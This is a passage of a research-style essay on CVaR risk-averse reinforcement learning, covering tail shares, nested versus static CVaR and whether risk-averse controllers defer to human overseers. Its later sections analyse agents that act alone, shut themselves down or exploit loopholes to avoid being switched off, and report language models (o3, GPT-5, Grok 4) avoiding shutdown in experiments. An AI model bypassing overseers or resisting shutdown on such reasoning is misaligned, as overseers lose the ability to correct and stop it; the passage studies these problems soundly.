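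Some researchers keep harm and performance separate so that they don't have to weigh one against the other. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, maximise reward while requiring that a separate quantity, the cost, exceed a limit in at most 2% of episodes. In their three test environments, the cost is a walking robot's battery use, a robot's contact with hazardous areas, and the number of times an agent steps on icy tiles. They set the limits at levels a policy could feasibly meet. However, a limit still implies a trade-off between harm and performance, and someone has to decide whether it is a good one. On the battery task, their method exceeded the limit in 0.2% of episodes and earned a reward of 81, while an unconstrained method exceeded it in 69% and earned 1,321.

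Wang and colleagues put everything on a single cost scale in a synthetic example of energy storage. The operator pays 3 for each unit of power it buys, earns 1.5 for each surplus unit it sells, and pays 4 for each unit moved into or out of the battery and 2 for each unit in storage. The network always has power to sell, so a shortage only means that the operator has to buy some. If customers could lose their supply, the designer would need a price for that too, and it might well determine most of the tail. Wang and colleagues also apply CVaR to the cost of a single operating period, so ten bad periods in a row count the same as ten scattered ones. The length of time that a loss covers is part of its unit, and pooling many decisions into one loss can also change the attitude to risk.

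### Learning from a few bad episodes

Engineers have a reason to prefer large tail shares regardless of anyone's attitude to risk, because a larger share leaves more episodes to train on. The basic training procedure keeps only the worst αN of N episodes, where α is the tail share. Greenberg and colleagues used batches of 400, which leaves 20 episodes at a tail share of 5% and four at 1%. Luo and Delage updated their policies after every 20 episodes, which leaves two at 10%.

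Tangri and Calliess showed that, under some regularity conditions, the variance of a CVaR estimate relative to the square of the true CVaR grows in proportion to 1/(αN), where α is the tail share and N is the number of episodes. Reducing the tail share from 5% to 0.5% therefore requires about ten times as many episodes for the same relative precision.

But a large tail share does not help with the rarest disasters. Tangri and Calliess note that if costs occur less often than the tail share, only the episodes with a cost carry information. Under option C, only one episode in 1,000 carries information, whether the tail share is 5% or 0.5%, and a batch of 400 episodes has only a 33% chance of containing a disaster.

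Greenberg and colleagues distinguished this waste of data from a second problem, which they called "blindness to success". During standard training in their maze, the agent took the safe long route in up to half the episodes of a batch. Those episodes went too well to be among the worst 5%, so the trainer discarded them all. In most updates, the agent had reached neither the guard nor the goal in the worst episodes, and each of those episodes had a loss of exactly 32. The procedure weights each episode by how far its loss exceeds the estimated VaR, which was also 32, so every weight was zero and the policy stopped changing.

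Larger batches do not solve this. Greenberg and colleagues proved that if a quarter of episodes tie for the worst result and the tail share is 5%, a trainer using batches of 400 has less than a one-in-ten-million chance of escaping within a million updates. The long route does have the best CVaR, so the fault lies in the training procedure.

Their own remedy in 2022 was to start with a tail share of 100% and lower it to the target over the first 80% of training, while sampling more episodes with dangerous conditions. Both parts were necessary in the maze, because an agent trained with the gradual schedule alone learned the short route. In a driving game with a tail share of 1%, the combined method reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the alternatives they tested. The method requires some control over the training conditions, which is usually possible in a simulator but often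 not in the real world.

### Return capping and quantile gradients

Mead and colleagues instead keep every episode. Their method, return capping, raises any loss L below a threshold t up to t and then minimises the ordinary average. This works because the average of max(L, t) differs from the average of max(L − t, 0), the term in the minimisation formula, only by the constant t. They proved that if t is the VaR of the best policy for CVaR, any policy that minimises the new average also has the best CVaR. A successful episode counts as a loss of t instead of being dropped from the data, so training can favour the actions that led to it. The method caps only good results, so large losses still count in full.

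Nobody knows the right t in advance. After each update, Mead and colleagues move t part of the way towards the current policy's VaR, but keep it below a preset loss, such as one slightly smaller than the loss from doing nothing. In the mazes, the final policy was very sensitive to this preset loss.

CVaR at a tail share of 10% is the average of the VaRs at all tail shares from 0 to 10%. Unlike CVaR, VaR can be improved step by step within an episode, using good and bad episodes alike. Luo and Delage therefore combine the usual CVaR update with an update based on the average VaR, called a quantile gradient, which they can phase out as training goes on. The objective stays the same, though they have not shown that the VaR part converges from every starting point.

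*CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (Jeong and Hong, 2026) compares both remedies with a new method for problems where the only decision is when to stop. The main test is a financial option that the holder can exercise on any one of ten dates. The new method learns from all ten dates on every simulated price path, including dates on which the holder did not exercise. This works only because the decision to exercise, like an investor's choice of portfolio, does not affect share prices. The method would not work for a reservoir controller, whose decisions change the water level.

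| Study | Test | Tail share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mead and colleagues | Betting game | 20% | Return capping had the best CVaR; the basic procedure learned to bet almost nothing |
| Mead and colleagues | Guarded maze, continuous | 5% | The safe route in all six runs with return capping, two of six with an improved version of the basic procedure, and none with the basic procedure |
| Mead and colleagues | Lunar lander | 20% | Return capping learned to land on the safe side without excessive caution |
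| Luo and Delage | Maze | 10% | Quantile gradients settled on the safe route; return capping did so only in some runs |
| Luo and Delage | Lunar lander | 20% | Only quantile gradients led to landings on the safe side almost every time |
| Luo and Delage | Balancing a pendulum | 20% | Quantile gradients combined high returns with avoiding the risky area; return capping did not reliably avoid it |
| Jeong and Hong | Option exercise | 20% | The new method had the highest average CVaR in all 24 set-ups, sometimes by a tiny margin |

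Return capping did worse in Luo and Delage's maze than in the one Mead and colleagues used. The two results do not really conflict, because the mazes were different and Luo and Delage left out a technique for reusing episodes that Mead and colleagues had relied on. In the option test, Jeong and Hong found that the basic procedure sometimes learned to exercise the option almost immediately, in three of ten runs in one set-up. Neither remedy failed this way in the 12 set-ups where all shares were equally volatile. Quantile gradients nearly matched the new method in some cases, with a CVaR of 89.375 against 89.378 in one, but took four to five times as long to train.

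These improve on the basic procedure, but the tests provide little evidence about rare disasters. None of the three studies used a tail share below 5%, and the dangers were common. The guard appears in one episode in five, and in the lunar lander every landing on the risky side adds random noise to the score. Luo and Delage acknowledge that designing environments with realistic reasons for risk aversion is a separate research problem.

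Engineers still have to measure a well-trained policy's CVaR, which can also take many resource-intensive runs. In *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) propose running more tests on the parts of a process whose uncertainty affects the tail most. For a dam, that might mean simulating gate failures many times and ordinary inflows only a few. The method applies when engineers can test each part separately.

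### Where researchers get their tail shares

Researchers rarely explain the tail share they use, and when they do, the reason is usually technical. Greenberg and colleagues describe 1% to 5% as common. *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR* lists 5%, 1% and 0.1% as typical. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Time-Consistent Risk Measures* (2023) lists 5% among its experimental settings, next to the learning rate and the discount factor. Mead and colleagues use 20% for some tests and 5% for others without explaining why.

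*Toward Scalable Risk Analysis for Stochastic Systems Using Extreme Value Theory* (2022) justifies choosing a value below 5% as a way to emphasise rare outcomes with serious consequences. This supports a small tail share but doesn't establish how small it should be, and C and D show that even 4% would be too large for some rare outcomes.

Other papers choose the tail share by results. *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (2022) compared four tail shares on a task of inserting a peg into a hole and preferred 50%, which performed best and kept the amount of computation reasonable. *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tried tail shares in steps of ten percentage points under different wind conditions, found that users could not easily identify the correct one, and proposed adjusting it automatically. Both papers judge a tail share by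 failures or scores. An algorithm can find the tail share that does best on such a measure, but someone must first decide how much ordinary performance to give up to prevent a failure. *Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels* lets the tail share change over time as tolerance for risk changes, but someone must still specify that tolerance.

This matters little in a paper that compares algorithms, because a fixed tail share makes the comparison fair and a crash in a lunar lander simulation harms no one. It becomes a problem if a utility company copies 5% from such a paper into a system that controls a dam. The company could instead start from concrete choices, for example by asking the people affected whether they would rather live with C or D. If they prefer D, and the losses of 300 and 31 already reflect what they care about, a designer using pure CVaR needs a tail share below 0.97%.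 The engineers can then work out how many simulated years the training will take.

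## When the risk is evaluated: once at the start or again at each step

Losses in a long episode arrive one at a time. A reservoir controller that runs for a year may face a flood in March with nine months of decisions still ahead. The designer therefore has to choose when to evaluate the risk as well as how much of the tail to consider, and the timing can change the policy as much as how much of the tail is considered.

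### Static and nested CVaR

Static CVaR is the CVaR of the total loss, evaluated once before the episode begins. Nested CVaR, also called iterated CVaR, applies CVaR again at every step to what is still to come. Chen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback*, define it for rewards. For losses L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, their definition becomes

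L₁ + CVaR_α(L₂ + CVaR_α(L₃ + …))

where each CVaR uses the probabilities as they stand at that step.

Two fair coin flips each lose 1 on tails, and the tail share is 50%. The total loss is 2 with probability 25%, 1 with probability 50% and 0 otherwise. The worst half contains every case with a loss of 2 and half of the cases with a loss of 1, so the static CVaR is 1.5. The nested calculation starts with the second flip. Its worst half is tails, so its CVaR is 1 whatever the result of the first flip. Adding this 1 to the loss from the first flip gives 1 after heads or 2 after tails. The worst half is again tails, so the nested CVaR is 2.

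| Number of flips | Average loss | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR | Chance of losing as much as the nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 in 4 |
| 10 | 5 | 6.23 | 10 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 20 | 10 | 11.76 | 20 | about 1 in a million |

Static and nested CVaR express different attitudes to risk, so neither is an estimate of the other. Static CVaR is based on bad totals. Nested CVaR adds bad luck at each step to bad luck at all the others, so at a tail share of 50% it treats 20 coin flips as if all 20 were certain to land tails.

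Nested CVaR also depends on how the outcomes are revealed. If someone flipped both coins out of sight and announced only the total, nested CVaR would be 1.5. One drawback Petrik lists is that two policies with identical distributions of outcomes can get different scores. A controller could become more cautious just because it makes decisions every hour instead of every day.

A designer can make nested CVaR less cautious by using a larger tail share at each step, but there is no simple conversion between the per-step tail share and the static one. With ten steps and a tail share of 93.3% at each, no episode is weighted at more than about twice its probability, the same limit as static CVaR at 50%. Yet the nested CVaR of ten flips is then 5.36, well below the static 6.23.

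Gagne and Dayan give an extreme example with a tail share of 10%. One option has a 90% chance of gaining 2 and a one-in-10,000 chance of the worst outcome, a loss of 5, which occurs only after a series of events that each have a probability of 10%. Nested CVaR treats each of these events in turn as certain, so the agent chooses a sure loss of 4 over this option.

Chen and colleagues prefer the nested form because it controls risk tightly throughout the process, not just in total. They also proved that, in the hardest cases, the number of episodes needed to learn it to a given average accuracy grows in proportion to (1/α)^(H−1), where α is the tail share and H is the number of steps. With ten steps, this factor is 512 at a tail share of 50% and about 500 billion at 5%.

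### A plan that gambles after a loss

Static CVaR has a different problem. In another invented example, an early storm causes a loss of 10 in half of all years. Later each year, whether or not the storm came, the controller can release water for a guaranteed loss of 2, or hold it and lose either 0 or 3.5 with equal probability. The tail share is 50%.

When the risk is evaluated before the year begins, the years with an early storm are exactly the worst half. The static CVaR is therefore the average loss over those years, which is 12 if the controller releases and 11.75 if it holds, so the best plan is to hold.

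Suppose the storm has come, and someone applies the same CVaR to the remaining decision. Releasing loses 2, and holding loses 3.5 in the worst half of cases, so this person releases. Counting the 10 already lost doesn't change the choice, since it adds 10 to both losses.

Economists call this time inconsistency, because the plan that is best under a measure at the start is no longer best under the same measure later. The failure of independence that switched the ranking of options A and B also causes this. At the start, the storm-free years fill the better half of the distribution, and the tail covers all the storm years. After the storm, only the storm years are still possible, so the tail covers just the worse half of them.

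In a storm-free year, the controller could waste another 6 units without changing the static CVaR of 11.75, because the total would stay below 10. The mean-CVaR objective penalises such waste but does not remove the inconsistency. The best initial plan would still be to hold, because holding has both the better average and the better CVaR. After the storm, however, releasing would be better under the same objective if λ, the weight on CVaR, were above 1/7.

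### When the designer and the overseer disagree

Suppose a utility adopts CVaR at 50% as its official attitude to risk. The designer trains the controller on static CVaR, and a duty engineer checks its decisions with the same measure. After an early storm, the engineer sees the controller holding water, compares a CVaR of 3.5 with one of 2, and overrides it. By the designer's calculation, the override raises the CVaR from 11.75 to 12, so it looks like a mistake. Neither of them has misjudged a probability, so better forecasts will not settle the disagreement. The increase of 0.25 is also one factor in whether such a system would allow itself to be stopped.

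These disagreements typically follow a loss. Once a loss is large enough to put the whole episode in the tail, static CVaR is risk-neutral about everything that remains. To the engineer, the controller will seem to be taking risks to recover its losses. In a storm-free year, the same override would not affect the designer's objective.

Gagne and Dayan found the same pattern in a simulated grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and can leave on the right for a gain of 3 or on the left for a loss of 2. Each move may knock it down a row, with moves to the right twice as likely to do so, and falling off the bottom brings a loss of 15. At a tail share of 18%, the plan made at the start is to move right from every square, even in the bottom row. An agent that began in the bottom row with the same tail share would move left. Other researchers later showed that the method Gagne and Dayan used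 to compute the plan can miss the best policy, so the plan's details are uncertain, but the storm example shows the same effect in exact arithmetic.

### Re-evaluating, changing the measure or holding to the plan

One reply is to let the system re-evaluate the risk at each step, as the engineer does. If it does this without anticipating its own later choices, it will start plans that it does not finish. In the grid, this agent set off to the right and turned back after being knocked down. Gagne and Dayan describe a smaller example with a tail share of 10%, in which an agent chooses its first move because the full plan has a CVaR of 0.7, measured as a gain. It then abandons the plan halfway, and the policy it follows has a CVaR of 0.

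Nested CVaR avoids this because each evaluation already takes the later ones into account. A controller trained on it releases the water after the storm, and an engineer who uses the same nested measure will agree. In the storm example, nesting raises the static CVaR from 11.75 to 12 and slightly raises the average loss. Over many steps the sacrifice can be much larger, and in the grid the nested agent headed for the exit on the left from the start. Brazil's electricity dispatch nevertheless uses a nested form. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a proof that the only time-consistent risk measures are those that iterate static ones, so a designer who wants consistency must use some kind of nesting.

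Another option is to change the risk measure. The average, the worst case and the entropic risk measure are all time-consistent, and each gives the same result whether it is applied once or at every step. Petrik notes that among translation-invariant risk measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes, no other kind has this property. In the storm example, the better choice under an entropic measure is the same before and after the storm, which is to hold the water with γ = 0.1 and to release it with γ = 0.2.

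The drawback of the entropic measure is that it depends on scale, as described earlier, so the designer would have to set γ and the unit of loss together. Petrik also considers the measure hard to interpret.

The remaining reply is that the engineer should hold to the plan, judging each decision by the calculation made at the start of the year and letting the controller gamble after a storm. This achieves the lowest static CVaR, but the engineer has to accept a risk now because of a calculation that includes years that can no longer happen. The decision also depends heavily on when the episode begins. If the utility's accounting year started just after the storm, releasing the water would give the lowest static CVaR. A utility that holds to the plan therefore needs a better reason for its starting date than the accounting calendar.

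### Why static CVaR needs a running total

Ordinary reinforcement learning can work backwards from the last step because the average of the later averages is the overall average, which Petrik calls the tower property. CVaR lacks this property, as the coin flips show, so the best policy for static CVaR may depend on what has already happened.

A different gamble in the storm example illustrates this. Holding the water has a 10% chance of losing 15 and otherwise loses nothing, while releasing it still loses 2. The reservoir is in the same condition whether or not there was an early storm.

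| After an early storm | After no storm | Static CVaR at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Release | 11.5 |
| Hold | Hold | 12 |
| Release | Release | 12 |
| Release | Hold | 12.3 |

The best policy takes a different action in each case, although the cases differ only in past loss. A controller whose only inputs are the water level and the forecast cannot follow this policy.

With the threshold t fixed in the minimisation formula for CVaR, the task is to minimise the average amount by which the total loss exceeds t. The controller therefore needs to remember its remaining budget, which starts at t and falls by the size of each loss. Here the best t is 10. After a storm, the budget is used up and every further unit of loss counts, so holding, with an average loss of 1.5, is better than releasing, which loses 2. Without a storm, the whole 10 remains. Releasing is then better because it stays within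 the budget, while holding has a 10% chance of exceeding it by 5.

Researchers still use this approach. The algorithm in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (2026) tracks the remaining budget as one extra number while it learns from an unchanged environment. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same technique when the rewards come from unreliable human judgements.

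The budget matters to an overseer because it explains why a controller acts differently in two situations that look the same. An engineer who cannot see the running total may well mistake a correct decision for a fault.

### The limits of dual decompositions

A budget has no natural upper or lower limit, so many researchers considered these methods inefficient. In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed tracking the tail share instead. Their method uses the dual form of CVaR, which expresses it as the average loss under the most harmful permitted probabilities. After each chance event, the method multiplies the tail share by the factor by which those probabilities change the event's original probability. In the first storm example, they double the chance of a storm, so after a storm the tail share rises from 50% to 100% and the controller becomes risk-neutral.

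This dual decomposition was attractive because the tail share always lies between 0 and 1, and because a single calculation appeared to give the best policy for every initial tail share. Several papers claimed that the method was exact if the grid of tail shares was fine enough.

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved these claims wrong in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*. In one of their examples, an agent has an even chance of receiving a reward of 200 or facing a choice between three actions. The safe action pays 0. The middle one has an even chance of gaining 400 or losing 100. The third has the highest average. At a tail share of 50%, the middle action is best, with a CVaR of 50. The dual method gives a CVaR of 100 and selects an action whose true CVaR is 0.

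The error arises because the action depends on the running tail share. The policy takes the safe action at tail shares up to 50% and the third action above that. A proper evaluation of the safe action would put all the weight on the episodes that reach the choice, giving 0. But in the method's calculation, shifting weight to those episodes also raises the running tail share above 50%, where the policy switches to the third action and earns more. The lowest value in the calculation is therefore 100. When the system runs, it reaches the choice with a tail share of 50%, takes the safe action and gets 0.

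Hau and colleagues showed that the resulting shortfall can be arbitrarily large and can occur at any tail share strictly between 0 and 100%. Using a finer grid does not remove it. The decomposition is still valid for evaluating a policy that ignores the running tail share, and methods that track past losses do not have this problem.

*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, from 2025, identifies when the reported and true values differ and proves that the method can make a policy look safer than it is, but never more dangerous. For an overseer who relies on the reported figure, this is the worse kind of error. Some policies have no error, but the paper leaves open how to recognise them without computing the true CVaR separately. In a simulator, a designer can estimate the true CVaR by running the finished policy many times and averaging the total losses from the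 worst share of runs.

The same paper proves that one policy cannot always be optimal for every initial tail share. In the three-action example, the best policies for initial tail shares of 25%, 50% and 75% all reach the choice with a running tail share of 50%, but each takes a different action. No rule based only on the situation and the running tail share can match all three, whatever algorithm produces it. The paper recommends training for one chosen tail share, but says the dual approach is still useful in practice because a fixed range from 0 to 1 is easier to divide into a grid.

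A utility that expects to revise its tail share after public debate should therefore not rely on a dual method to keep that share adjustable. Tracking the budget may work better. In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026), the algorithm first learns what to do for every remaining budget on a grid, and only then uses the tail share to choose the starting budget. Changing the tail share then requires a new search for the starting budget, but no retraining of the controller.

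## Whether a tail-risk agent lets itself be stopped or corrected

A utility can change a controller's tail share between years, while the system is out of service. During the year, the controller operates the gates, and its training affects whether it waits for approval or accepts a shutdown. In the simplest model, a controller trained with CVaR to avoid disasters has a reason to let a person check its plans. With small changes to the model's numbers, the same objective makes it act or shut itself down without asking.

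### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a single decision by a robot that works for a human. The robot is considering an action but does not know how good the result would be for the human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Being off has a value of zero, whether the robot or the human chose it.

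Suppose the human is faultless, meaning that they allow the action exactly when it would help them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that asking is never worse on average than acting without asking or switching off, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could help or harm the human. They compare this to a standard theorem that free information never has negative expected value.

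In an invented example, a robot can act alone, ask a human first, or switch itself off. The action gains 10 with probability 90% and loses 20 with probability 10%. Asking avoids the loss, so it is worth 2 more on average than acting alone, the next-best choice. It also keeps the gain, so it is worth 9 more on average than switching off. The advantage over acting alone shrinks as the robot becomes surer that the action is good, and reaches zero at complete certainty.

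The result also requires the human to choose whether to switch the robot off. If lightning sometimes hit the off switch at random, waiting would give the robot a mixture of acting and being off, and no mixture can beat the better of those two options.

### The same game under CVaR

Acting brings a loss of L (negative if it is a gain), switching off brings a loss of 0, and asking a faultless overseer brings the smaller of the two. Asking is therefore at least as good as the alternatives in every case, not just on average, so it ranks at least equal first under any measure that satisfies monotonicity, as CVaR does at every tail share. A designer's attitude to risk therefore cannot make deference to a faultless overseer a mistake.

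However, CVaR can make asking pointless. Suppose the tail share is α and the action would be harmful with probability α or more. The overseer then stops the action in at least that share of cases, and each stop has a loss of zero. The worst α share of cases therefore all have a loss of zero, so asking has the same CVaR as switching off. The table shows this for the example above at a tail share of 5%.

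| Choice | Loss if harmful (10%) | Loss if helpful (90%) | Average loss | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act alone | 20 | −10 | −7 | 20 |
| Ask a faultless overseer | 0 | −10 | −9 | 0 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A CVaR agent has a strong reason not to act alone here, but no reason to ask instead of shutting down, because the gain of 10 lies outside the tail. Any loss from asking, however small, therefore makes the agent switch off. If each question takes up 0.1 units of an engineer's time, for example, asking has a CVaR of 0.1. An agent that minimises the average loss would accept a loss of up to 2 in order to ask.

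The designer can remove the tie by raising the tail share. At 20%, half of the tail consists of gains of 10, so asking has a CVaR of −5. The designer can also give the average some weight. With λ = 0.9 in the mean-CVaR objective, the agent will ask as long as the penalty for a question is less than 0.9.

### An overseer who makes mistakes

Real overseers are not faultless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. To study less extreme cases, they assumed that the human errs more often when little is at stake, and that the robot's belief about the value U of the action follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of asking is then

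σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's decisions follow the value of the action closely. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if someone overruled it that often at random. A confident robot with an unreliable overseer will therefore not ask.

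Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, exaggerating the robot's uncertainty gave it more reason to ask but reduced the value it produced, and that value fell more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped these assumptions and allowed any error rates. The average gain from asking is the probability that the action is good, times the chance that the overseer allows it, times its average gain, minus the corresponding product for a bad action and its average loss. If the overseer in the example wrongly blocks 10% of good actions and wrongly allows 10% of bad ones, this gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 20 = 7.9.

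| Choice | Average loss | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | −7 | 20 |
| Ask an overseer who errs 10% of the time | −7.9 | 4 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |

An agent that minimises the average loss still asks the overseer, but a CVaR agent now strictly prefers to shut itself down. In 1% of cases the overseer approves a harmful action, and these cases make up a fifth of the tail. In the other four-fifths, the overseer stops the agent and there is no loss. The overseer stops a good action nine times as often as it approves a harmful one, but this has no effect on the CVaR.

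Training the overseer better does not help much. If the overseer approves only one harmful action in a hundred, the CVaR of asking falls to 0.4, still worse than zero. The agent will keep shutting itself down unless the overseer is perfect or the designer changes the objective. The agent will ask instead if the designer sets the tail share above 21%, or sets λ below about 0.66 with a tail share of 5%.

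A system like this usually shuts itself down, so people rarely need to stop it. But it gives up an average gain of 7.9 per decision, and a utility company that bought it to run a reservoir would soon replace it or override its shutdowns.

### When handing over is the dangerous part

The opposite can also happen. In a second invented example, acting has a 70% chance of gaining 10 and a 30% chance of losing 20. The controller can instead ask an engineer to decide. The engineer never approves a harmful action, but 2% of handovers go wrong and lose 100, perhaps because the water rises while the controller waits for an answer. The controller can also switch itself off, which leaves the gates unattended and loses 50.

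| Choice | Average loss | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | −1 | 20 |
| Ask | −4.86 | 40 |
| Switch off unattended | 50 | 50 |

On average, asking is clearly better than acting alone. At a tail share of 5%, however, failed handovers make up two-fifths of the tail under asking, and the agent acts alone. The ranking switches at a tail share of 10%, below which the agent prefers to act alone, so making it more cautious by lowering the tail share makes it less willing to defer. With the tail share fixed at 5%, any λ above about 0.16 also makes the agent act alone.

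The engineer would see a controller, trained to avoid disasters, opening the gates without permission. If the 2% estimate is correct, the designer's objective requires this, and the best remedy is probably to improve the handovers, since the agent would ask permission if fewer than 1% of them failed or if a failure lost less than 50. If the estimate is wrong, the agent is avoiding oversight because of an error in the simulator, and the engineer may not get the chance to discover the error.

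Overseers can also make mistakes because they lack information. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) describe an AI that helps someone delete files. The computer runs an old or a new operating system, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The available code works on only one of the two systems, with equal probability, and only the AI knows which. Running code that works gains 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. Running code meant for the new system on the old one crashes it and loses 5, while running code meant for the old system on the new one loses only 1.

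If the AI always asks, the human does best by allowing the code only on the new system, for an average gain of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The best plan therefore has the AI sometimes bypass the human, even though the human is perfectly rational and shares the AI's aims. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which, under the best plan, the AI defers less when the human has more information or the AI has less.

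CVaR changes the best plan for these payoffs. At tail shares below about 58%, the pair does better if the AI switches itself off when it has old code and asks when it has new code. This plan avoids every loss and has an average gain of 1.25. But it ties on CVaR with never running any code, as in the faultless case.

### The loss assigned to a shutdown

In the first fallible-overseer example, the designer chose to give a shutdown a loss of zero. Suppose the designer instead assigns a loss of k to every shutdown, whether the controller or the overseer initiates it.

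| Loss k for any shutdown | Agent that minimises the average | CVaR agent, tail share 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | asks | switches itself off |
| 5 to 20 | acts alone | switches itself off |
| above 20 | acts alone | acts alone |

The CVaR agent never has a positive reason to ask, whatever the value of k. When k is below 20, asking leads to a loss of at least k in 19% of cases, so the CVaR of asking cannot be lower than k, the loss from a certain shutdown. When k is above 20, being stopped by the overseer is the worst possible outcome, and acting alone limits the loss to 20. When k is exactly 20, all three choices tie.

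*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) describes a similar "knife edge" for agents in general. An agent with an ordinary complete ranking of outcomes is neutral about a shutdown only if it values stopping and continuing exactly equally. If it values continuing slightly more, it may resist the shutdown, and if slightly less, it may try to cause it. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between futures of the same length and to choose at random between futures of different lengths. Under some further conditions, such an agent behaves as if it could not affect when it will be shut down. To combine this with CVaR, a designer would presumably have to compute a separate CVaR for each possible length, since a single CVaR of the total loss ranks short futures against long ones.

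A simpler remedy is to assign different losses to the two kinds of shutdown. In the first fallible-overseer example, the agent asks if a stop by the overseer carries no loss and switching itself off carries a loss greater than 4. However, this penalizes the agent for switching itself off, which it should sometimes do without waiting for anyone. A reservoir controller, for example, should not be penalized for closing down safely after its questions go unanswered for ten minutes. *The Law of Stop* (2026), which discusses legal rules for AI agents, says the safest design is sometimes a machine that stops itself and only then summons a person. It also cites Green's study of 41 oversight policies, which concluded that people cannot perform the checks these policies rely on.

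The right loss also depends on the situation. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) defines the problem relative to a particular situation, because people may want different shutdown behaviour in different circumstances. Stopping a controller on a dry day does almost no harm, but stopping it halfway through a flood release could do more harm than letting it finish.

Tests on language models also suggest that whether a system accepts shutdown depends heavily on what it has learned, or been told, about stopping. Thorstad reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. Three models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and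 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its figure to 2%. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated shutdown avoidance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad concludes that these results are weak evidence that models resist shutdown when both the request and the reasons for it are clear.

Even a loss that varies with the situation leaves a loophole, because the controller can affect the situation. If it lets the water rise until nobody can safely switch it off, the engineer will reasonably leave it running.

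### Shutdown instructability

Some researchers have tried to make agents defer to humans by means other than setting the loss for a shutdown. None of the four designs below uses CVaR, so one has to check their proofs to see whether a designer could combine them with it.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines shutdown instructability, which has three parts. Obedience means that the agent shuts down, along with any other systems it has created, whenever the human tells it to. Vigilance means that the human tells it to shut down whenever, given what they know, stopping has a higher expected value than continuing. The agent is responsible for ensuring this, so it must not deceive the human or withhold information they need. Caution means that stopping the agent at any time has an expected value of at least zero, which closes the rising-water loophole.

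Carey and Everitt proved that an agent with all three properties has a non-negative expected value for the human. They also showed that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to passing a test of control. An agent passes if it still does at least as well as shutting down would when the human changes their mind about what they want. The test covers only changes of mind that leave the human vigilant.

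Earlier methods meet these conditions only under strong assumptions. One method gives the agent a compensating reward when someone shuts it down, so that it expects the same reward either way. This removes the agent's reason to resist, but also leaves it with no reason to maintain equipment that it would need only during a shutdown. The approach behind the off-switch game can fail if the human is irrational or if the agent starts with a mistaken belief about what people want. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that the game's result is also weaker when the agent is overconfident.

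Carey and Everitt's algorithm maximises reward subject to the three conditions. It is sound, but checking vigilance and caution requires the human's true utility function, and anyone who had that could train the agent to maximise it directly. In practice, a designer would have to use approximations, such as penalising irreversible changes to make shutdown less harmful. The proof also requires the human to be vigilant with probability one, which few duty engineers could manage.

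A designer could replace expected reward with CVaR in this algorithm and keep the three conditions. The guarantee would still hold, because the proof uses only the conditions. The caution condition would also reveal the problem in the handover example. If the engineer stopped the controller every time, the average loss would be 2, so asking would fail that condition until the utility made handovers safer.

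The conditions themselves are harder to express in terms of CVaR. Carey and Everitt assume that any risk aversion is already in the human's utility function, and CVaR does not fit there because it violates the independence axiom. A designer also cannot simply replace each expected value in the definitions with CVaR, because the proof averages over the separate situations the human might face, and static CVaR lacks the tower property that this step needs. An engineer who stops the controller whenever continuing has the worse CVaR can therefore make the CVaR of the whole year worse, as in the earlier example of a storm followed by a gamble. The step works with nested CVaR, because an improvement in every later situation can never make the nested total worse. A designer who wants vigilance and caution to reflect the same attitude to tail risk should therefore use the nested form and accept the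 extra caution it brings.

### The Oversight Game

Constant oversight takes a lot of human effort. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, study how to limit it to the moments that need it. They leave a trained system unchanged and add a layer that decides at each step whether to "play" or "ask". The human decides at the same time whether to "trust" or "oversee", without seeing the layer's choice. The system's proposed action goes ahead unless the layer asks and the human oversees, in which case the human can replace the action or shut the system down.

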